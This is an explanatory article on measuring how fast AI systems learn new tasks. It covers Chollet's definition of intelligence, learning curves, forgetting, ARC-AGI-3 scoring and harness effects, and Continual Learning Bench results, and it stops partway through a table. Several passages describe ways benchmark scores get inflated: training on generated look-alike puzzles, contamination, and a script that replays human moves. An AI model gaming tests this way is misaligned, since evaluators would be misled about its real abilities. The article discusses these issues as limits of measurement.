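# Measuring how quickly AI systems learn a new job instead of what they already know

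## Learning ability and present skill

In AI testing, present skill is how well a system does a task before it has any experience with that task or its setting. Learning ability is how much the system improves with a given amount of experience on a new task. Most AI tests measure only present skill. They are static benchmarks, collections of separate tasks in which nothing carries over from one task to the next, so a system's score doesn't reflect whether it would do far better on its hundredth task than on its first.

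Suppose an insurance office hires two claims clerks, Ruth and Daniel. Ruth has done similar work before and settles 70% of claims correctly on her first day. Daniel is new to the work and gets only 40% right, but he reads the corrections he receives and works out the office's rules. After 400 claims, he gets 88% right and Ruth gets 72%. An employer who tested both on the first morning would have picked Ruth, which is the right choice for a week's work but the wrong one for a year's. The employer could not have known this from the first morning's results.

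Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare operations. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical trial of a new procedure that is worse than the old one when a surgeon first tries it but better after long practice. The trial's average result can favour either procedure, or neither, depending only on how experienced the surgeons are.

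### What a model keeps after release

An AI system may not be able to resemble Daniel at all. A language model is a neural network, a very large array of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. Developers train the model on huge quantities of text, adjusting the weights until its output becomes useful, and then adjust them further, for instance with human ratings of the model's answers. They normally freeze the weights at release. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, praise or correction in a chat does not change the weights, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is drawing on notes in a separate database.

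*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as stateless. A model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next and works only from its weights and the text it is given. That text must fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once.

To do a job rather than just answer a question, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, notes, memory and history. The harness puts the instructions and the history so far into the context window. The model writes out its next action, such as opening a file or running a search. The harness then carries out the action and adds the result to the history, and the process repeats. A model working this way is called an agent, and one complete attempt at a task or game is called an episode. Nothing from one episode carries over to the next unless the harness saves it.

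### Where later learning can be stored

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned earlier. A system that does this therefore needs to store what it learns, which it can do in its context window, an external memory or its weights.

Learning in the context window is the quickest kind to arrange. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged, which researchers call in-context learning. By early 2026 several developers offered windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters long), and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels. But a bigger window may not be enough. The model has to reprocess the whole window at every step, so old information costs money each time, and models tend to miss facts buried in the middle of a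 long text. An agent that runs for long enough will overflow any window. In experiments for *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which covered three families of tasks, agents failed abruptly exactly when the facts they needed lay further back than the window reached. Many harnesses delay this by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary but risks dropping a detail that matters later.

An external memory, such as a file of notes or a searchable database, survives the end of the session, and the harness fetches entries from it when they seem relevant. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent such a memory and let it record verdicts on its work and corrections that arrived afterwards. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only search a fixed collection of documents, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved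 tasks. People can also inspect and edit the notes or give them to a different agent. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) weighs this advantage against the space the notes take up in the context window. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists problems that arise as a memory grows, such as irrelevant retrievals, polluted entries, and lessons from old tasks that do harm on new ones.

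The remaining option is to train the model further, so that the experience changes its weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues extract general lessons from records of an agent's use, then train those lessons into the model so that it no longer needs to look them up. This change is harder to reverse than an addition to a memory. Anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

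Researchers disagree about whether notes amount to learning. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare an agent's memory to a diary: a lesson written in a diary helps only if its owner opens it and the new situation looks enough like the old one, while a lesson the owner has absorbed is available in every situation.

They also make the point mathematically. Suppose a field has 20 basic concepts, which form 190 pairs, and the right answer for each pair follows a rule that was not in the model's training. Suppose too that the frozen model, shown some solved pairs, gets at most half of the unseen pairs right. To reach 90% accuracy overall, the memory must then hold at least 152 of the 190 pairs, because only stored pairs can make up the shortfall. This minimum grows with the square of the number of concepts. For a suitable learner that changes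 its weights, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the rule is, and may be far smaller.

This argument assumes that the model cannot work out the rule from the examples it reads. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result no longer holds once it can, and stronger models probably can more often. The dispute matters less for measurement than it seems to, because testers can record improvement wherever it is stored, as long as they report what the system was allowed to keep alongside the score.

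### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The idea of scoring improvement owes much to François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He described skill as the output of the process of intelligence, whose efficiency depends on three other quantities.

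Priors are whatever the system has at the start that is relevant to the task. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning, and Chollet counts only what is new to the learner. In a course of a hundred steps, only the first ten count against a fast learner that gets everything it needs from them, while all hundred count against a slow learner that needs the whole course.

Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations require more than the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. The training data label the point at −0.75 "false" and the point at 0.15 "true", and the shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

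On Chollet's measure, a system scores highly if it reaches high skill on tasks that require substantial adaptation, starting with little knowledge and using little practice. The score is roughly skill multiplied by generalization difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience.

Skill alone does not measure learning ability, because developers can produce skill with enough data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that records the right action for a great many situations and, in a new one, copies the action from the most similar entry. For a video game, where a computer can generate unlimited practice data, a big enough table could play superbly, but it would be useless for anything else. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When the public got access, players who were not champions found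 reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. We can infer that a person who plays at that level is able to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but we cannot infer the same of a machine that reached that level in a different way.

Something similar seems to have happened to Chollet's own test, ARC, a set of puzzles in which coloured grids follow a hidden rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, gave the puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours, though the prompt neither named the test nor gave the colour code. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats this as a sign of contamination, which means that a test's content, or something very similar, was in the model's training data. The colour names are good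 evidence of exposure, but they can't be used to work out how much of the score came from it. The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a new set of unfamiliar games that scores a system by the number of actions it needs.

Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only valid one, and he accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when the only goal is to do one known task. For example, an office that will only ever handle one kind of claim does not need to care how its software became good at handling it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

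Chollet thought it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, and for a model trained on a large part of the world's text it looks hopeless. Testers instead use tasks that they hope are new to everyone. They may also compare the AI's score with a human baseline, which has to exclude practice too. For example, in its early trials of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counted only each person's first run at a game (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

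### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Here are the two clerks again, with their accuracy at five points:

| Claims handled so far | Ruth: correct in 100 | Daniel: correct in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 50 | 71 | 58 |
| 100 | 72 | 70 |
| 200 | 72 | 82 |
| 400 | 72 | 88 |

The starting score, 70 for Ruth and 40 for Daniel, measures present skill. The rate is the improvement per unit of experience. Daniel gains 30 points over the first 100 claims and Ruth gains 2, but Daniel gains only 6 over his last 200, so a rate means little unless we know which claims it covers. The final score, 72 for Ruth and 88 for Daniel, is the score when measurement stopped. Had the office stopped at 100 claims, Ruth would still have been ahead.

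The amount of experience used is the figure most easily left out of published scores. It can be reported as the total, which is 400 claims each for Daniel and Ruth, or as the amount needed to reach a set standard. If the standard is 80 in 100, Daniel reaches it somewhere before his 200th claim and Ruth never does. Chollet recommended the second measure, with a fixed skill level that every system being compared can reach. The unit also matters, because an agent that makes hundreds of quick attempts in an hour may look efficient per hour but inefficient per attempt.

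If we interpolate linearly between the points in the table, Daniel becomes more accurate than Ruth at about the 117th claim, but his total of correctly settled claims does not pass hers until about the 290th.

Ruth and Daniel also differ in headroom, the distance between the starting score and the best possible score. Ruth has 30 points of headroom and Daniel has 60. Daniel closes 80% of his and Ruth about 7% of hers, so he is the better learner on this measure too. But a clerk who began at 95 could gain at most 5 points, so we could infer almost nothing about that clerk's ability to learn from a flat curve. Prior knowledge can also both raise the starting score and make the next lesson easier to absorb. A steep curve alone therefore does not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

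### Forgetting

The clerks' table leaves out whether learning a new job erases old skills, which matters a great deal for machines. Suppose Daniel moved from motor claims to household claims and, after a month, could no longer settle a motor claim. This would be alarming in a person, but it is a standard result in neural networks. Researchers have called it catastrophic forgetting since they first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

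Training a model on a new task can weaken its older skills because the same weights serve many tasks. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current examples. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the more steps a developer takes, the less likely the weights are to suit the old examples as well. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (November 2026) describes the problem as persistent. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, cites work by Luo and colleagues in which continued training eroded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater losses in larger models across a range of one to seven billion weights.

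Some of the loss may be less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues also cite experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model still had the underlying knowledge but could no longer apply it properly to the old task. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) also distinguishes lost access from lost knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a user who needs the old task done today.

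The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, or set aside separate weights for each task. All of these methods face the stability–plasticity trade-off, in which a network that learns new things more easily also forgets old ones more easily. Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn, even when nothing restricts changes to their weights. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on a succession of languages and found that the models eventually became worse at learning from a Vietnamese test set. The decline took longer to appear in larger models, but the researchers doubt that size alone would prevent it. Their largest model had 314 million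 weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, which is tiny by current standards.

Leaving the weights unchanged does not avoid the trade-off. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods of teaching one small model, Qwen3-8B, three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. The model was retested on all three throughout. The drop in a subject's score between the end of its own stage and the end of the whole sequence directly measures forgetting. One method, GEPA, never changes the weights and only rewrites the model's standing instructions. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but after the biology stage that score fell nearly to its starting level. Only SDFT, which changes the weights but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, finished at or above its starting level in all three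 subjects.

The ranking changed when the task was to keep up with monthly changes to facts on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the new facts best, though it lost some of the unchanged ones. SDFT did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale that runs to 1. The researchers call the failure to revise an outdated fact "catastrophic memorizing". They tested a single small model with its reasoning mode off, so the order of the methods may well differ for larger systems. Even so, a tester who looked only at the finance score during the finance stage would have ranked GEPA as a fast learner and missed that almost none of the gain lasted.

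## Unfamiliar puzzle games scored by actions taken (ARC-AGI-3)

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also new to the game. All the learning happens within one game, which usually takes a person a few minutes, so the test does not measure forgetting.

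### What a player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for AI systems starts "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and draw only on basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

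In the public game ar25, for example, moving a blue shape left moves an orange one right, like a reflection. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how two Claude models played the game's first level. Opus 4.8 worked out the reflection rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions. The older Opus 4.7 took 136 actions of trial and error and never stated the rule.

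Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random play sometimes solves, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. A player who misunderstands the game may therefore clear the early levels and then get stuck. Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of another game, dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted each other.

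ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. It never uses the public games for official scores. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

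### How the score works

An action is a move that affects the game, and thinking between moves costs nothing. The technical report calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Apart from a cap, the formula for one level is:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed. If it is 10, the scores are as follows:

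| AI's actions | Baseline ÷ AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |

The last row is ARC Prize's own example, but it shouldn't occur in official testing. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions humans took on a level, which is 50 actions here. An unfinished level scores zero.

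A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline earns extra credit, but the ratio of baseline actions to model actions is capped at 1.15. The technical report gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, although its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on those four levels, it scores 12%. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. If the model finishes the game, speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others, so it can score 100%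 without matching people on every level. The overall score is the plain average across games.

The score combines the moves a player spends working out a game with the moves that anyone needs to win it, so it is not a pure measure of learning. If a level takes even an expert 40 moves, a player who explores for 5 moves finishes in 45, and one who explores for 15 finishes in 55. The first player needed a third as many moves to learn the game but used only 18% fewer actions overall. ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions an expert would need and treats the gap between that figure and the best first attempt as the actions spent on learning, but the score does not use that estimate.

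### The human baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved, and got through about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

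ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this rule, and a typical person would do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

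At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and no level could score above 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who finished each level and raised the cap to 115%. It did so partly because a lucky run could set a baseline that skilled players couldn't reach. In at least one game, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route. The foundation had also seen players easily beat the baseline on most levels but lose points overall because of one slow level.

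ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point. That average probably understates the effect on a system in the middle of the scale, because squaring magnifies it. If the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12, the score of a model that took 16 would rise from 25% to 56%. But no model scored in that range in March, and every later model has been scored against the new baseline, so the change explains almost none of the rise in scores since.

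The launch scores are useless for ranking models. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and zero for xAI's Grok-4.20. The technical report, as revised in April, gives 0.40%, 0.20%, 0.50% and 0.10% for the same models, in that order, which moves Opus from third place to first. An easier baseline can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell, so something else must have changed too.

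A new prompt in June may have mattered more. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only their next action, so they had no notes to consult on later turns. The new prompt stated explicitly that models could carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

### Scores from March to November 2026

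By September ARC Prize was reporting scores under two conditions, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The table gives a selection of official scores by date of release or test:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
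| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The paired scores for later models come mostly from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each model's best score, gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 but doesn't name the harness. The harness is presumably the Provider Adapter, since the model's Standard score is lower.

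With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model, once it understands how a game works, usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

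The games also separate models that score about the same on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's older set of static puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the harness, which the list does not show, but the ARC-AGI-2 scores alone gave no reason to expect one so large.

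### Why the same model has two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at puzzle games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

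OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other uses compaction instead of deleting old moves. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point gain came entirely from the change in what the harness retained.

ARC Prize had good reason to rule out special harnesses at launch. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from zero to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored zero with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games but didn't help the model learn others.

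OpenAI used general settings that any customer can use, not ones designed for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet accepting such settings while still rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The comparison with Opus 5 was also flawed because OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games and Opus 5's official 30.2% was not.

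The Provider Adapter uses the developer's features for preserving reasoning and compacting history. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. Astra wrote its notes in shorthand. One note recorded which cells to click to work a mechanism, and another listed the order in which to extend and retract its parts.

A Standard score therefore measures how well a model learns a game when it must also decide what to write down, under the same conditions for every developer. A Provider Adapter score better indicates how well the model learns in the products people use. But several leading models now score so close to 100% with the adapter that it can no longer rank them, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Top scores on the Standard harness are not yet that close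 to 100%, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra there by 11 points.

For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098. TNW notes that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the rise was from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

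Builders of specialised systems compete separately, without internet access. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and no one won the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so whatever the model learned about them was in its context window or those files. By ARC Prize's own reasoning, a score like this is weaker evidence of general learning ability, because part of it comes from the work of the people who designed the system.

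### Objections

With squaring, a model that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores only 25%, which looks harsh. ARC Prize argues that a plain ratio would give 50% for what it considers clearly inferior play, and would be too generous to systems that try everything until something works. That is a fair reason to penalise waste, but squaring can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system takes twice the baseline number of actions in every game, while another matches the baseline in 30% of games and fails the rest. The second system wins 30% to 25% with squaring, but loses 50% to 30% with a plain ratio, even though the first would be more useful for many jobs.

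People who sign up for paid puzzle sessions may not be a fair sample of humanity, although ARC Prize says it did not select participants for puzzle-solving experience or ability, and its volunteers came from a range of ages and occupations. A bigger problem is probably that participants had no incentive to save actions. They got a $5 bonus for solving a game, however many actions it took, and with several games to play in 90 minutes, it made sense to click around and see what happened. A model can think at length before each move. The models aren't told how the scoring works either, but Astra's 51.7% saving may partly reflect the participants' incentives. However, the baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat. For the last level of bp35, it is based on two people.

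It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games are to a given model. ARC Prize suspects that its older puzzles are contaminated, which can happen even without copies of the test. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions, and repeat this until the model has little new to learn for the real test. The same method could work for puzzle games, and a high score doesn't show how much of this practice a model has had.

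To protect the test, the foundation makes the private games unlike the public ones, requires developers not to keep the test data, and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. That gap has become hard to interpret. The technical report describes the public games as easier by design, and in June Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and about 1.5% on the semi-private set. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, without explaining the reversal.

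ARC Prize largely accepts the objection that its games are too simple to represent real work. In its September post, it described them as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", unlike the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and players see immediately when they have completed a level. A new claims clerk may wait weeks to hear that a decision was wrong, and the rules may have changed by then.

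The foundation had also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra had artificial general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

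## The same system with and without its past experience (Continual Learning Bench)

Continual Learning Bench is a set of six tasks, each a long series of related problems, such as questions about one database or poker hands against the same opponents. Testers run every system twice, once letting it keep its experience from one problem to the next (the stateful run) and once erasing that experience before each problem (the stateless run). The difference between the two scores is the gain. This compares each system with itself, rather than with people as ARC-AGI-3 does.

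Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. Its short name, CL-Bench, is easy to confuse with CL-bench, a separate test of learning from supplied text that appears in the comparison table of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

### Problems that are worth learning from

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for admitting a task. The task must leave plenty of room for improvement, more than better general training alone could achieve. Its problems must share some hidden structure that a system can work out and reuse, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. The environment must also give informative feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, so that the system can apply what it learns from early problems to later ones.

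People often asked Parth Asawa, who leads the project, why he didn't just chain existing test questions together. In his talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), he answers with the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its problems share no structure, so solving the first does little to help with the second. An excellent learner and a system that cannot learn at all would therefore both produce a flat curve on a chain of AIME problems. A system that already knew enough mathematics could also score highly without learning anything.

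Testers can use existing questions if they choose them for what they have in common. The codebase task uses 19 bug reports from SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. The reports come from only two software projects, and each project's reports span no more than a year. An agent that has found the main code and worked out how to run the tests can fix the next bug in fewer steps. But both projects are public, so models may have seen their code in training, which makes the headroom condition harder to guarantee.

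### Forty questions about one database

The database task resembles the first weeks of a data engineer's job at a new company. The agent must answer 40 plain-English questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. It gets no description of the ten tables, so it has to query them to find out what they contain. It can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question.

The researchers disguised the column names, changing price to "prc", timestamp to "ts" and verified purchase to "vrf". They also made the data inconsistent. Electronics prices are in cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes. One column holds an out-of-date average rating, and only for 30% of office products.

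A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the query budget used, and a wrong answer scores zero. For example, one question is how many verified purchases there are in Electronics, with a budget of 15 queries. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent with no experience might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes, and the agent has to work out which of its lessons still apply. A new column has updated Electronics prices, but the old column is still there, so an old query still runs and returns an outdated price. Dates for musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original values disappear. A new attributes table replaces the old one, which stays in the database under a new name with some of its rows missing.

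Asawa said in the talk that the model knows a migration has happened and gets feedback when its answers are wrong. But *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a later study that reuses the task, describes the migration as unannounced. That would make the test harder, because the agent would first have to notice the change.

### Gain and normalized gain

For each problem, the calculation is simple:

gain = stateful score − stateless score

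A difficult question lowers both scores and a strong model raises both, so the difference between the two scores is mostly the effect of experience. On the fifth problem, for example, the gain is how much the system benefited from the first four.

The tasks have different units, such as poker winnings and the share of a query budget. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide each system's average gain on a task by its headroom:

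normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) ÷ (maximum − stateless)

Here are two systems on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Headroom | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

System A's gain is three times as large as B's, but both closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. Whether they learned equally well is a matter of judgement, since the last few errors may be the hardest to remove. Mistakes in the baseline also affect the normalized gain more when the baseline is close to a perfect score. If both true stateless scores were 0.02 higher, A's normalized gain would fall to 0.22 and B's to 0.17.

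The formula uses scores averaged over the whole task, including the early problems, when a system has little experience to use. Normalized gain therefore usually understates how much better a successful learner is by the end.

Gain alone can make a system that starts badly look good. In a task about studies of a fictional disease, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but finished with the lowest score. It would have done better by giving every group of patients the study's average survival rate. The researchers therefore also report normalized reward, which measures how good the work was. It uses the same formula as gain, but replaces the system's own stateless score with GPT-5.4's. A reward of zero means that a system with all its experience did only as well as GPT-5.4 with none.

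Reward alone has the opposite fault, because a strong model can score well without learning anything, as Ruth nearly did in the insurance office.

### Results from June 2026

Asawa and colleagues tested five models with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest is full history, which keeps the record of all earlier problems in the context window for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model keeps and updates its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, use compaction.

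The table shows all 12 combinations, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers gave them. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| Way of keeping experience | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
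| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
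| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history led on both measures, though its lead over Claude Code is well within the margin of error. Dedicated memory systems did not clearly beat full history with any model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full history on both gain and cost, while ACE cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad cost slightly more than full history and gained less. The notepad did better than full history only with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was also cheaper, but the intervals overlap.

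The table's margins for gain are too narrow because they reflect only the variation among the five stateful runs, and the researchers ran each stateless baseline just once. Subtracting the published gains from the scores gives GPT-5.4's stateless poker winnings, which range from 64.5 big blinds in Codex to 141.9 in ACE (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Both figures come from the same model with no past experience to use. The harnesses differ even when their memories are empty, so part of the spread may be real, but part is probably luck.

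The official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists somewhat different figures for the same 12 systems, without an explanation. Full history and Claude Code tie at 24.1% with Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a higher gain than full history (22.4% against 18.9%), but full history has the higher reward. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. On this evidence, full history was about as good as the best memory systems in June, but we can't say it was better.

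### Differences between tasks

The averages hide large differences. The table gives the normalized gain of Sonnet 4.6 with full history on each task, worked out from the published totals:

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
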